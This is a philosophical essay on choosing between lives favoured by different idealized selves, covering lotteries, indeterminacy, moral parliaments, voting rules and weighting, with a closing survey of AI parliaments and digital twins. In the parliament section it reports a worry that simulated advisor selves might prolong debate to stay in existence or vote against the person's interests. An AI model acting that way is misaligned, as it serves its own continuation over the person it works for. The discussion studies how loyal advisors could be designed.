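Maya could also hold a new draw at each important decision, which may seem fairer because no self would lose everything in a single draw. Suppose her life has two stages. If one self directs both stages, her life is worth 1 to that self and 0 to the other. If each self directs one stage, her life is worth only 0.1 to each, perhaps because Maya trains for ten years in a profession and then abandons it.

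A single draw for the whole life gives each self an expected utility of 0.5. With two separate draws, each self has a 1/4 chance of winning both, a 1/2 chance of winning one and a 1/4 chance of winning neither. Its expected utility is then (1/4 × 1) + (1/2 × 0.1) + (1/4 × 0) = 0.3, so both selves would choose the single draw.

Two separate fair draws can never be worth more than the better of a single draw and a planned division of the life. The two draws agree half the time, which amounts to holding one draw, and disagree half the time, which amounts to dividing the life, so their value is the average of those two plans. Separate draws do better when the stages depend less on each other. If a divided life were worth 0.7 to each self, two draws would be worth 0.6, compared with 0.5 for one draw, but Maya could give each self 0.7 by dividing her life deliberately. Separate draws also make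 it less likely than a single draw does that a self gets nothing, but a planned division removes that risk.

Lotteries that take place over time raise a different problem. In the Journal of Ethics & Social Philosophy (2023), Marie Kerguelen Feldblyum Le Blevennec discusses a case from Gerard Vong. Two sailors, A and B, fall overboard, and the ship has only one buoy. The captain draws lots and B wins, but before the captain throws the buoy, C and D fall in too. According to Vong, Broome's theory implies that A has already had his chance, so the captain should draw again between B, C and D. C and D would then each have a 1/3 chance, while A and B each had only a 1/6 chance overall because they fell in first.

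Vong would hold a new draw with a 1/4 chance for each of the four sailors. Broome objected that this ignores B's win in the first draw, and suggested adjusting the later chances instead. Feldblyum Le Blevennec develops his suggestion by leaving A out of the second draw and giving B a 1/2 chance and C and D 1/4 each. Because B had only a 1/2 chance of winning the first draw, every sailor's overall chance is 1/4. If B wins again and E then falls in, B gets a 4/5 chance in the next draw and E gets 1/5.

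Maya could use this method if she discovered more idealized selves after tossing her coin. If the Scholar had won and two new selves appeared a week later, a second draw could give the Scholar a 1/2 chance and the new selves 1/4 each. The method's implications are less clear if Maya wants to draw again at forty. The sailors are competing for a buoy that nobody has used, but by forty Maya will have used up much of her life. If a whole life is a single good, the Carer has had her chance and a new draw would ignore the Scholar's win, but if each stage is a separate good, the Carer can ask for a new chance. The two-stage example suggests treating a life as one good when its stages depend heavily on each other.

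The sailors example also raises the question of what a lottery winner has a claim to. Vong imagines that B wins a defective buoy, which would save him but cause him great stress. The captain then finds a good buoy, throws it to B and throws the defective one to A. It would be absurd for B to complain, so Vong concludes that winning didn't give B a claim to that particular buoy. Feldblyum Le Blevennec replies that B may have a claim but no reason to press it, since he is better off. If B had won the good buoy and got the defective one, he could fairly complain even though he survived.

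Her reply is persuasive about sailors. If it also applied to idealized selves, the Scholar could object when the lottery picks research and Maya then discovers the mixed life and switches to it. But if the selves are only standards for what is good for Maya, there is nobody to object, and she can reconsider as soon as she learns of another option.

### Picking when nobody has a claim

A person may also have reason to pick at random when nobody is owed a chance. Robert Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, imagines that Alpha is about to enter a machine that will alter him so much that there will be no fact about whether he is Omega, the person who comes out. Alpha cares only about himself. He can spend a small sum now on a party for himself or use it to arrange for Omega to become rich. Each column below gives the utilities under one way of settling whether he is Omega.

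| Alpha's choice | Alpha is Omega | Alpha isn't Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | 100 | −100 |
| Keep the money | 10 | −90 |

If Alpha had a 50% chance of surviving, he could average across the columns, and investing would have the higher average, 0 against −40. But neither column is correct, so he isn't waiting to find out which one is. Williams considers a strict rule called Caprice, which permits an option only if it is best by some standard. Under Caprice, Alpha may either invest or keep the money.

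Caprice would also allow Alpha to choose the same way every time he got such an offer. Williams thinks somebody who always ignored Omega's interests would in effect be treating Omega as another person, although it is indeterminate whether he is. He therefore adds a second rule, Randomize, under which the chance of choosing an action equals the proportion of standards that favour it. He doesn't assume that every kind of indeterminacy calls for this rule, so applying it to idealized selves needs a further argument. If it does apply, Maya should choose between research and care with a 50% chance of each.

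Williams distinguishes this kind of choice, choosing at random, from choosing to randomize, as in a lottery. If you take one of two equally good cupcakes for no particular reason, you have chosen it at random. If you decide to toss a coin, you have chosen a third option, whose value depends on what the coin might bring about. For Maya, the coin is worth 0.5 by both standards. The Scholar ranks research above it and the Carer ranks care above it, so under Caprice she may choose either life but may not commit herself to the coin.

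Caprice would forbid the mixed life even if it were worth 0.99 to each self, which seems a good reason for Maya to reject the rule. The more lenient rule forbids an option only if some alternative is better by every standard. It would still forbid the coin, because both selves prefer the mixed life. If Maya couldn't have the mixed life, the lenient rule would allow the coin as well.

Alpha's case gives another reason against separate draws. Suppose that after he invests, the broker offers him half his money back if he cancels Omega's riches. Selling back would leave him with 5 if he is Omega and −95 if he isn't, so one standard tells him to refuse and the other tells him to accept. If he picks a standard at random for each choice, he has a 1/4 chance of investing and then selling back. That would leave him worse off by both standards than if he had kept his money, which would have given him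 10 or −90. Williams concludes that the choices must be linked. For example, Alpha could pick one standard at random at the start and keep to it.

Nobody can plan every choice in advance, so Williams also describes a way to do this gradually. After each choice, the person drops the standards that would have forbidden it. Suppose Maya has ten equally weighted selves and must decide whether to take a laboratory job, then whether to buy a house near her grandmother. Three selves want only the job, two want only the house and five want neither. None wants both, because the laboratory is too far away. Maya has a 3/10 chance of taking the job. If she takes it, only the three selves who wanted it remain, so she will refuse the house. If she turns it down, the other seven remain, and she has a 2/7 chance of buying the house. Two independent draws would have given her a 6% chance of ending up with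 both.

Ruth Chang reaches a similar conclusion about options that are "on a par", where neither is better but they aren't exactly equal. If two options were equal, any small improvement to one would break the tie. But an extra £500 a year for research probably wouldn't settle whether Maya should choose research or care. Suppose she turns down the better-paid research post for care, and later gives up care for the same post without the £500. Each choice may be reasonable alone, but together they lose her £500 a year for nothing. Williams (2016) discusses Chang's argument in *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values* and explains this by indeterminacy about how much the conflicting values should count. No single way of settling how much they count supports both choices.

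Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, asks what someone should do when she is torn between two things and doesn't know which she will get. Suppose a coin toss has put a research contract in one envelope and a care contract in another, and Maya can't see which is which. Somebody then adds £10 to the left envelope. If Maya could see the contracts, an extra £10 wouldn't settle her choice. But both envelopes give her the same chances of research and care, and the left one also has £10, so Hare thinks she should take it. One might object that Maya already knows she wouldn't prefer the left envelope if she saw what was in both. Still, the £10 gives her a clear reason to take the left one now, and it is hard to see any reason to take the right one.

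If this is correct, Maya can compare gambles even when she can't compare the lives they might lead to. The same reasoning counts against tossing a coin when the mixed life is available, since the mixed life offers better prospects by both the Scholar's and the Carer's standards. It also makes picking at random look worse than *Caprice* suggests. If a friend knew that Maya was about to pick at random between research and care, persuading her to lead the mixed life instead would improve her prospects by both standards.

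### Tossing a coin for a life

Even when no compromise is available, many people would think it frivolous to toss a coin between whole lives. Williams agrees that settling a serious conflict this way "seems inappropriate and callous". In one of his examples, Alpha must decide whether Omega or a third person will do forced labour. A coin toss seems callous there partly because the labour falls on someone other than Alpha. Maya is mainly risking her own future, so the complaint against her would be that she is careless.

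That objection would be fair if she tossed the coin to avoid thinking, but she may first have spent months learning what both selves know and looking for a life that suited them both. High stakes don't make a lottery frivolous. Feldblyum Le Blevennec mentions organs and public health insurance, neither of them trivial, as goods that we might distribute by lot.

Maya may still feel anguish after the draw, and Williams thinks this is appropriate. If you are indifferent between two bales of hay, you can take one and forget about the other. But when the stakes are high and there is no fact about what you should do, you can wonder afterwards whether you chose rightly, because someone with the same evidence could have made the opposite choice and would now think you wrong. On Williams's account, the choice can still be permissible in a weak sense, since nobody who stays neutral on the unsettled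 question can condemn it. So Maya's anguish wouldn't show that she shouldn't have picked.

Living with the result may be harder. When an experiment fails after ten years, the fact that the coin came up heads will give Maya no reason to begin another. On Williams's account, acting on one view commits a person to the judgement behind it, which suggests a partial answer. If the Scholar wins, Maya has to adopt the Scholar's reasons for valuing research, and these are real reasons to carry on. The coin explains only why she adopted them instead of the Carer's. This will work if she can come to see research as the Scholar does. If she can't, she will have spent her life on research only because of a coin toss.

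People who defend the draw as fair to the selves also have to say what the Carer gains from it if she loses, since she never holds a ticket or hopes to win. But experiencing the draw can't be essential. A captain who secretly draws lots to decide whom to save treats the sailors more fairly than one who saves his friend, even if the loser never hears about the draw. The losing sailor still had a real possibility of surviving, and surviving would have been good for him.

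The fully informed Carer had no such possibility, because she would not have existed whichever way the coin landed. The gamble is worth 0.5 by the Carer's standards, which gives Maya a good reason to prefer it to one worth 0.4 by those standards, other things being equal. But that value can't compensate the Carer for losing.

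## A parliament of idealized selves

A draw between the Scholar and the Carer picks the life that one of them puts first, so it can't give Maya the mixed life, even when both selves would prefer that to the draw. They would do better to make a deal beforehand, and a moral parliament lets them. It is an imagined assembly in which each view holds seats in proportion to its weight, and delegates bargain and vote.

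### From moral theories to selves

The idea comes from Nick Bostrom's *Moral uncertainty* (2009), a blog post about how to act when you don't know which moral theory is correct. You imagine that each theory sends delegates to a parliament in proportion to how probable you think it is. The delegates bargain and vote, and you do what the parliament decides. Bostrom offered this as a metaphor and didn't think it was exactly right. In his example, someone gives 90% probability to egoism, which tells her to look after only herself, and 10% to total utilitarianism, which tells her to produce as much happiness as she can. Her parliament will mostly favour her own interests, but the utilitarian delegates can give way on most issues in return for getting their way on the few they care about most. She might therefore donate part of her income to research on risks to humanity's survival and otherwise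 live selfishly.

Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, developed the idea in more detail. In their main example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. Forty of her 100 delegates care only about human welfare, and they want the pie because she would enjoy it most. Thirty care about vertebrates but not clams, and want the linguine. Ten care about all animals and want the curry. The other twenty think eating pork is always wrong and don't mind which of the other dishes she has. The largest group prefers the pie, and the linguine is acceptable to the most delegates. Newberry and Ord nevertheless think the parliament would probably choose the curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it.

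Muehlhauser and Williamson applied the parliament to a single person in their survey of ideal advisor theories. They would simulate many versions of her, starting at different times in her life and developing in different ways, and appoint some of them to a parliament. For example, we could start with Maya at twenty and at fifty, and simulate two versions from each age, one with a career in a laboratory and one with a career in a hospital. The four resulting members might disagree even if they all ended up with the same information.

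Muehlhauser and Williamson don't specify how many seats each version should get. Bostrom could allot seats by probability, but if there is no fact about which of Maya's selves is right, her parliament needs some other basis.

The parliament also needs members who are on Maya's side. A reader of the survey worried that the simulated selves might prolong the debate to stay in existence, or argue for whichever life would make Maya most like them. They might also decide that she wasn't really them and vote for the most amusing result. The obvious remedy is to appoint only advisors of Railton's kind, who by definition want what is best for the actual person. The method of idealization would then have to guarantee that it produces such advisors, because voting won't make disloyal members loyal.

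### Sobel's four objections

Muehlhauser and Williamson argue that their parliament avoids three of Sobel's four objections to ideal advisors. It avoids the first, "too many voices", because trading and voting combine the advice of a person's selves at different ages. The second and third concern the distortion and madness that serial amnesia might cause. No member of the parliament has to live all the lives, so nobody needs amnesia.

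This deals with amnesia but not with Sobel's reason for considering it, which was that some lives can be judged only by someone who has lived them. A member who has lived a life of research still has to judge a life of care without having lived one. Muehlhauser and Williamson accept this because they want a reasonably accurate estimate of what is valuable for a person, not a definition. Similarly, you might learn a lot about where to live by asking ten people who each know one city well, even if each overrates her own.

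Sobel's fourth objection was that an advisor used to a far better existence might think her ordinary counterpart would be better off dead. Muehlhauser and Williamson concede that this objection plausibly still applies. If only a few members of the parliament felt this way, the others could outvote them. But if full information makes ordinary life look so poor, all the members will have the same bias, and voting won't correct it.

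One reader of the survey replied that an advisor who knew of a much better existence should recommend raising the person to it, not killing her. Anyone who could create such an advisor could presumably raise the real person too. Yudkowsky instead suspected that the objection arises because people judge their situation against what they are used to, and a loss typically hurts about 2 to 2.5 times as much as an equal gain pleases. The advisor would feel an enormous loss if she had to live Maya's life, but Maya, who is used to it, would not. A well-designed advisor would predict how the life would feel to Maya. Yudkowsky's reply is more useful to someone like Maya, who is choosing between ordinary lives and can't decide to be raised to a higher form of existence.

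### Counting the votes

On what Horne calls the "democratic solution", a person should do whatever her idealized selves would choose by voting. The simplest method is plurality rule, under which each self votes for one option and the one with the most votes wins. This works well enough when there are only two options. With more, plurality rule can choose an option that most of the selves dislike. Suppose 40 of Greenie's 100 idealized selves want her to be a banker, 30 want her to be a conservationist and 30 want her to be a marine biologist. The last two groups don't much mind which of their two careers she chooses, but they detest banking. Banking wins with 40 votes, although it would lose by 60 to 40 against either of the others alone.

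We could require the winner to get more than half the votes, but then Greenie would have no answer. Horne expects many deadlocks when the stakes are high, since the problem arises from the selves' disagreement about what is best.

Comparing the options two at a time can fail in another way. Newberry and Ord give the standard example, in which three equal groups of delegates rank three options so that the majority preferences form a cycle. Suppose Maya has a third idealized self, the Teacher, and all three selves have the same number of seats. The Carer prefers research to teaching because research might at least help patients.

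| Rank | Scholar | Teacher | Carer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Research | Teaching | Care |
| Second | Teaching | Care | Research |
| Third | Care | Research | Teaching |

Two of the three selves prefer research to teaching, two prefer teaching to care, and two prefer care to research. Whatever Maya does, a majority will want her to do something else. If she obeyed every vote, she might leave teaching for research, research for care, and care for teaching, ending up where she started after bearing the cost of retraining. If she instead held only two votes, with the winner of the first facing the remaining life in the second, the life that entered last would always win, so whoever set the order of voting would decide how she lives.

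Horne thinks rankings would give a better picture of what the selves want than single votes do. People find it tedious to rank a long list of options, but idealized selves could do it instantly. In the Borda count, each voter gives 0 points to her last choice, 1 point to her second-to-last, and so on. The three lives in the table would get 3 points each, so this method gives Maya no answer either.

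The Borda count also ignores how strongly each self prefers one option to another. If the Scholar has 60 seats and the Carer has 40, and Maya's options are research, the mixed life and care, research gets 120 points, the mixed life gets 100 and care gets 80. These totals would be the same whether the mixed life was worth 0.99 to each self or 0.01. Suppose Maya then discovers a badly organized mixed life, worth 0.6 to each self instead of 0.7. Neither self would choose it over the ordinary mixed life, but adding it changes the totals to 180 for research, 200 for the ordinary mixed life, 120 for care and 100 for the new life. Under the Borda count, Maya should therefore switch from research to the ordinary mixed life because she has learned about an option that she shouldn't take.

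Under range voting, where the selves score each life from 0 to 1, research gets a total of 60, the mixed life 70 and care 40, and the badly organized life makes no difference. Newberry and Ord point out that range voting amounts to averaging the views' ratings, as long as nobody bargains or votes strategically. It therefore needs a common scale, which the parliament was supposed to avoid.

Some difficulty of this kind is unavoidable. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020), a paper on training software agents to follow several moral theories at once, draws on a theorem by Kenneth Arrow. The theorem covers voting systems that don't use chance, respect unanimous preferences, and rank any two options only by how the voters rank those two. Arrow proved that when there are three or more options and voters may rank them in any order, such a system makes one voter a dictator. Horne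 knows that pessimists find support in this theorem, but he is fairly confident that some procedure could overcome the technical problems.

He also has a hunch that voting would favour moderate lives, because the extreme selves would cancel one another out. The median voter theorem offers some support. If we can arrange the options along a line so that each voter likes an option less the further it is from her favourite, the middle voter's favourite can't lose a two-way vote. If Greenie's possible careers run from the mild to the extreme, and her middle self is a climate scientist, she won't have to become a terrorist. But Horne admits that her careers may not fit on a line, and that it is unclear why they should be ordered by extremity. The three lives in the table can't be arranged on such a line at all, because whichever one we put in the middle, somebody ranks it last.

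Also, under the theorem, the option that wins is the middle voter's favourite, which needn't be the middle option. Maya's original three lives fit on a line from research through the mixed life to care, but the Scholar has 60 of the 100 seats, so the middle voter is a Scholar and research wins. If most of Greenie's idealized selves were terrorists, her middle self would be one too.

### Bargaining in the shadow of a lottery

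Newberry and Ord prefer a different rule, which they call proportional-chances voting. The delegates negotiate, and then each casts one vote. Each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes.

Proportional-chances voting gives the larger side a reason to compromise. In an ordinary majority vote, the Scholar can win with her 60 of the 100 seats, so she has no reason to offer the Carer anything. Maya then does research, which is worth 1 to the Scholar and 0 to the Carer. Under proportional-chances voting without a deal, research would have a 60% chance and care a 40% chance, so the vote would be worth 0.6 to the Scholar and 0.4 to the Carer. Both would prefer the mixed life, which is worth 0.7 to each, so all 100 delegates have reason to vote for it, and it is certain to win if they do.

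Without a deal, the result is the same as a random dictator's. Newberry and Ord explain in a note that they avoid that name because a random dictator gets her own way entirely, whereas the winning vote in their parliament may have been for a compromise.

Delegates can also trade votes on one issue for votes on another. Suppose Maya has to choose a job and a house. The Scholar values getting its way on the job at 0.9 and on the house at 0.1. The Carer, who wants Maya to live near her grandmother, values the job at 0.1 and the house at 0.9. If each side votes for its own favourite on both issues, the Scholar can expect 0.6 and the Carer 0.4. If they trade votes so that the Scholar decides the job and the Carer decides the house, each gets 0.9.

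This trade is possible only if the parliament considers the two decisions together, so the parliament has the same small-worlds problem as the Nash solution. Newberry and Ord suggest using common sense and convening the parliament for decisions that matter and have reasonably clear options. Two people who follow this sensible advice might still group the same year's decisions differently and get different results.

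Newberry and Ord also think that some parliaments could choose compromises that no weighted average would. Suppose the mixed life were worth only 0.45 to each of Maya's selves. Averaging would never select it, because either research or care would always score at least 0.5. A parliament using proportional-chances voting wouldn't choose it either, though one might want it to, so that each self gets something. However the seats are divided, the two selves' expected values without a deal add up to 1, while the mixed life gives them only 0.9 in total, so at least one of them would do better to refuse.

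In Bostrom's version, the delegates believe the parliament will choose each option with a probability equal to its share of the votes, but it always takes the option with the most votes. The imagined lottery removes what he calls "the artificial 50% threshold", which would otherwise give a majority total control. Always taking the most popular option avoids the drawbacks of choosing at random. Newberry and Ord use the same device, so that a person never ends up with an option that almost all her delegates reject. They admit that members of a real parliament would eventually notice the deception, but they think we can stipulate that imaginary delegates don't.

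The deception is harmless when everyone votes for the mixed life. The mixed life would still win if the Scholar held out for a deal in which 40 delegates voted for research and 60 for the mixed life. But if the mixed life weren't available, research would win by 60 votes to 40, and Maya would do research for certain. The Carer would have believed she had a 40% chance when she had none, and the majority would have total control.

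The device also gives strange results when the seats are split 80 to 20. The Scholar can now expect 0.8 without a deal, so she won't accept the mixed life unless some of the votes go to research. Both selves would gain from a deal that gave research 48 votes and the mixed life 52, or from the reverse split. To the delegates, these deals look almost the same. But the final count brings back the 50% threshold, so Maya leads the mixed life under the first deal, while under the second she does research and the Carer gets nothing.

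Idealized selves raise a further problem, because many philosophers define them as having full information. A fully informed Scholar would know that no lottery was coming and that her 60 votes were enough. We could avoid this by giving each self a delegate who shares its preferences but doesn't know the rules. These delegates would be little more than a way of picturing a Nash-style bargain that starts from the random dictator's result. The Nash solution selects a particular deal, though, while Newberry and Ord leave the delegates to find one.

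### A vote by the mad

Muehlhauser and Williamson's worry about a mostly mad parliament is more serious under some voting rules than others. Suppose 70 of Maya's 100 members are mad, but in different ways, so that no more than five of them want the same thing. Under plurality rule, the 30 sane members could win by voting together. Under proportional-chances voting, which is designed to protect minorities, some mad proposal would have a 70% chance of winning, and the sane members would have to offer the mad ones concessions to prevent that.

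A natural reply is to choose the members more carefully. We might exclude any self who can't follow an argument or remember what she wanted an hour ago. These tests don't depend on what she recommends, so we can apply them without deciding in advance how Maya should live. It is much harder to justify excluding Greenie's eco-terrorist this way, since she may reason perfectly well. If we exclude her because we find her values appalling, we are using our own view of a good life to decide who may vote on it. That may be right, but then part of the answer comes from us rather than the parliament.

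### Why a vote should settle anything

Another reader of the survey asked why a parliament should be able to compare the good of one person's different selves when few people think it can compare the good of different people. If 51 citizens vote for a new road and 49 vote against it, nobody would take the vote as a measure of how much each of them would gain or lose.

This objection would be decisive if the parliament were supposed to measure anything. We accept votes between people for reasons other than measurement. Citizens need a peaceful way to decide, they can take part, and the losers may win next time. None of these reasons applies to the Carer, who may never exist and can't take part in later votes. Newberry and Ord also mention that political theorists don't agree on what an ideal parliament would be like. Anyone who tries to specify the moral parliament completely may have to settle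 that question first.

Yudkowsky would say that the objection rests on a misunderstanding of what the parliament is for. He compared the problem to building a chess program. Telling the programmer that the machine should make good moves, meaning moves that a wise and well-informed player wouldn't regret, is true but useless. She needs a procedure that a computer can carry out, such as searching through possible sequences of moves for one that ends in a win. Similarly, an AI that acts for people needs a method for turning many possible volitions into one decision, even when they all belong to a single person. Bostrom's parliament appealed to Yudkowsky because it sounded like such a method, and he didn't claim that it was a plausible ultimate theory of the good. He added that the number of voices a person has is a problem only if it exceeds what the available hardware can model.

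This is a good reply to someone who expects the parliament to define what is good for Maya. It also fits the view that her good is indeterminate. Another reader remarked that a theory of heaps should be vague, because it is vague how many grains make a heap. If there is no fact about whether research or care is better for Maya, a parliament that always produced an answer would be too precise to be a correct theory of her good. But an AI that has to book her a flight to one city or the other still needs an answer.

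A chess program can be judged by whether it wins, but there is no similar test of whether the Scholar and the Carer reached the right compromise. Different voting rules can also produce different compromises from the same preferences. A programmer can't implement the parliament until somebody chooses a voting rule, a way of selecting members and the number of seats each member gets.

Another criticism, from an online discussion of the model for moral theories, is that the delegates would never vote to learn anything. Suppose Kira could pay for research into whether clams suffer, and the findings would change how many delegates each theory had. If the delegates agree about what the research might find, none can expect to gain seats on average, so they have no reason to fund it. Someone suggested that each delegate should instead predict the findings assuming its own theory is correct. All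 the delegates would then expect the research to help them and would vote for it. The criticism is less serious for Maya's parliament, because Maya couldn't use research to find out which of her selves is the right one if there is no such fact. But she could still learn that she has other idealized selves, and the Scholar and the Carer would have no reason to look for rivals.

### A verdict that leaves the person cold

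Horne thinks the technical problems with voting can probably be solved. His main objection is that the result would have too little to do with the person it is meant for. Under the democratic solution, what Maya has reason to do depends on a complicated calculation over the rankings of many idealized selves. Real people can't do this calculation, especially in the time they have to decide, so most of them would never know what they had reason to do.

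Even if Maya found out the result, she might not care, and Horne doesn't think this would make her irrational. The procedure is highly technical, and the selves who voted for the winning option may have done so for incompatible reasons. For instance, one Greenie might vote for the job in Brussels because she believes banks can save the forests, and another because she believes banks are destroying them and wants to sabotage one from the inside. The actual Greenie would learn that she should move to Brussels, but not why. Philosophers often base a person's reasons on her desires because they want those reasons to be able to motivate her, so this result is awkward for them.

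Horne doesn't regard the objection as decisive, and its two parts aren't equally strong. If a machine could do the calculation, Maya could ask it for the answer, just as she trusts a navigation system without knowing how it finds the route. That wouldn't make her care about the answer, but a good explanation might. Learning that the mixed life was a close second for both selves, and why each of them liked it, would give her something that could move her. A bare report that it won by 57 votes to 43 probably wouldn't. Horne's own solution is to let the actual person choose which idealized self to follow, so that the decision is hers from the start.

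### Parliaments in AI systems

Researchers have since applied the parliament to AI, usually with seats for moral theories. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) describes an automated parliament that would steer AI agents. If people gave utilitarianism a 40% chance of being correct and Kantianism and virtue ethics 30% each, the AI would simulate delegates in those proportions. According to the paper, this should make catastrophes less likely but would not guarantee that AI would benefit us. Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler propose a similar system, in which AI delegates for different moral frameworks debate a contentious question and then vote on possible answers. They also keep Bostrom's device of having delegates believe that proportional-chances voting will decide the outcome.

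Rethink Priorities, a research organization, has built a tool for dividing money between charitable projects. The user assigns credences to various worldviews, each of which combines moral theories, values and an attitude to risk, and the tool represents the worldviews as delegates. She can then compare several decision procedures, including the Borda count and Nash bargaining. Because the credences are her own, the tool is closer to a parliament for one person, but the worldviews are ones that anybody might hold and they aren't extrapolated from her.

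In *Accounting for Context* (2026), a machine's credences in moral theories change with its surroundings. In one example, it first favours utilitarianism but strongly favours deontology after the adjustment for a particular room. A parliament of selves could work similarly, perhaps by giving the Carer more seats in decisions about Maya's grandmother.

Other recent systems model individual users, but give each user a single representative. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a platform where an AI agent interviews its user, keeps a written record of her views, and uses it to state an opinion and rank proposals on her behalf. The platform then combines the rankings of different people's agents. *Guardian Angels* (2026) proposes a "digital twin" for each user, a language model that would imitate her personality, values and preferences. If Maya used either system, her disagreement with herself would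 have to be resolved before her agent could speak for her, and she might never learn how.

*From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) comes closer to idealization. It contrasts an AI delegate, which imitates a person's current choices, with an AI trustee, which acts in her long-term interests even when she would now choose otherwise. It also connects the trustee with Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition. But the trustee maximizes a single measure of her welfare, so whoever trains it must choose between the Scholar and the Carer, perhaps without noticing.

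In *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues (2025) let people talk with several possible future selves. Each participant described a major decision with two options. The system then produced a realistic, aged avatar of the participant for each option, and a third for a new alternative based on the participant's goals and values. For Maya, the third avatar could be very useful because it might suggest a mixed life she hadn't considered.

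Each of these avatars represents an older version of the person who has made a particular choice, and it needn't be fully informed or free of mistakes. If each one was glad of its own life and voted for it, every option would get one vote. To work as a parliament, the avatars would also have to rate one another's lives, finely enough to show that a researcher and a carer could both be fairly happy with something in between.

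## How the weights change the outcome

Even if Maya's possible selves rated one another's lives carefully, she would still have to decide how much each rating counted. Her weights can't be probabilities if there is no fact about which self is right, so they need some other basis. How much the choice of weights matters depends on which rule she uses.

### Maya's life at five weights

Suppose again that Maya can choose research, the mixed life or care. They are worth 1, 0.7 and 0 to the Scholar, and 0, 0.7 and 1 to the Carer. The table gives the chance of research as the Scholar's weight rises. The remaining chance goes to the mixed life, except under the lottery, where it goes to care.

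| Rule | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash, disagreement worth 0 to both | 0 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Nash, random dictator as the fallback | 0 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Lottery | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Majority vote, no deals | tie | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Weighted sum of utilities | 0 | tie | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the weighted sum, Maya multiplies each self's utility by that self's weight and adds the results. The mixed life always scores 0.7, and research's score equals the Scholar's weight, so research wins once that weight exceeds 0.7. In the majority vote, each self votes for its favourite, so research and care tie when the Scholar's weight is 0.5, and research wins above that.

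As the weights change, the outcome changes smoothly under the lottery and the two bargains but jumps under the majority vote and the weighted sum. Even the smooth rules can be sensitive to the weights. Once the weight exceeds 0.7, each extra percentage point raises the chance of research by one point under the lottery and by more than three under the first bargain. With the random dictator as the fallback, the mixed life stops being certain at a much lower weight, about 0.56.

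The jumps matter most if Maya knows the weights only roughly. Suppose the Scholar's weight is between 0.65 and 0.75. The weighted sum could then give her either the mixed life or a whole life of research, depending on a difference she can't measure. Anywhere in that range, the first bargain would give research a chance of at most 1/6, and a majority vote would choose research. If the weight is between 0.45 and 0.55, the majority vote's choice could change within the range, while both bargains and the weighted sum would always choose the mixed life. So Maya can't avoid the problem by picking the least sensitive rule, because which rule is least sensitive depends on roughly what the weights are.

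The rules also differ in how much they leave a self with little weight. When the Scholar's weight is 0.9, the Carer's expected utility is about 0.23 under the first bargain, 0.11 under the second, 0.1 under the lottery and 0 under the other two rules. When the Scholar's weight is 0.7 or more, the first bargain gives her exactly what the lottery would have, and the Carer gets all the benefit of avoiding the lottery. So someone who thinks a weight of 0.9 entitles the Scholar to a 90% share still has to specify what is being shared.

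Under the weighted sum, a weight has no definite meaning until we fix the utility scales. Doubling the Scholar's utilities to 2, 1.4 and 0 has the same effect as doubling her weight relative to the Carer's, so research would overtake the mixed life at a weight of about 0.54 instead of 0.7. The Nash solution doesn't depend on the scales, which is an advantage for anyone who has an argument about weights but none about scales.

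### One self, one share

The simplest proposal gives every idealized self the same weight, which fits Horne's view that they all have equal standing. With two selves, this puts Maya in the first column of the table, where three of the five rules select the mixed life. But equal weighting works well only if the list of selves is a good one.

Suppose whoever models Maya's reflection describes the Scholar in more detail and finds three versions of her. One would take up the cello in the evenings, one would take up the piano, and one would go to bed early. They all rate research, the mixed life and care at 1, 0.7 and 0. If we give each version an equal share, the Scholars have three of the four shares, and their weight rises from 1/2 to 3/4. Maya hasn't changed, but the result of every rule in the table has. The first bargain adds a 1/6 chance of research, the second adds a 52% chance, and the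 weighted sum switches from the mixed life to research.

There is no natural number of merely possible Scholars, because we can always describe one more who differs in some small way. If the three Scholars were actual people, it would be right to count them separately, even though they want the same thing. The extra Scholars would also add little as evidence, just as three newspapers that print the same agency report give us only one report.

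An obvious remedy is to divide the Scholar's original weight among her copies, so that each gets 1/6. If each copy gains x, together they contribute x^(1/6) × x^(1/6) × x^(1/6) = x^(1/2) to the Nash product, the same as the single Scholar did. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this property clone independence. They contrast it with the "my favourite theory" approach, on which a person follows the moral theory she finds most probable. A similar rule for selves would have Maya follow the self with the greatest weight. If the Scholar had 0.6 and the Carer 0.4, Maya would follow the Scholar, but if the Scholar were split into three versions with 0.2 each, Maya would follow the Carer.

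The lottery's odds and the weighted sum's result also stay the same when a self is copied, if we divide its weight among the copies. So does the result of a majority vote, provided the copies vote for the same thing. If each Scholar wanted a different laboratory, they could split their vote and lose to the Carer under plurality rule.

Dividing the weight requires a test for when two selves are the same. A strict test would require them to agree about every possible option, even evening hobbies. Hardly any two selves would pass, so near-identical Scholars would again count as separate. A looser test would require them to agree only about the options Maya has now. Suppose her three idealized selves are a chemist, a historian and the Carer. If Maya is choosing between research, the mixed life and care, the chemist and the historian count as one self and share a weight of 1/2. If she is choosing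 between chemistry, history and care, they count as two and have a combined weight of 2/3. The weights would then depend on whether she chose her subject now or next year.

If we also merged selves that are merely very similar, the weights would depend on where we drew the boundaries between them. Suppose Maya has eleven idealized selves. The first wants her to do forty hours of research a week, the next thirty-six, and so on down to none, with care filling the rest. Each is very similar to her neighbours, so if we merged every pair of neighbours, the Scholar and the Carer would become the same self. To prevent this, we would have to draw a boundary somewhere along the line.

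Equal weighting can still be useful. If Maya's selves fell into two tight groups with nothing in between, most reasonable tests would find two groups. But Horne's argument for equality applies to each self that meets the conditions for being ideal, not to groups of selves, so someone who gives each group an equal share needs another argument.

### Closeness to the actual self

Someone who doubts that all the selves deserve equal weight may want to give more weight to those that resemble the actual person. Horne discusses a stronger proposal, conservatism, on which the self most like the actual person wins. He compares it with the view, held by some philosophers, that when two theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists should prefer the one that requires them to change fewer of their existing beliefs.

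Horne thinks weighting selves by closeness is appealing partly because it seems to protect us from selves with very few values. One way to make a person coherent is to delete her values until the rest no longer conflict. An idealized Greenie who cared only about whales would be perfectly coherent, but most of us would hesitate to let her run Greenie's life. A self that kept most of what Greenie cares about now would seem a better guide.

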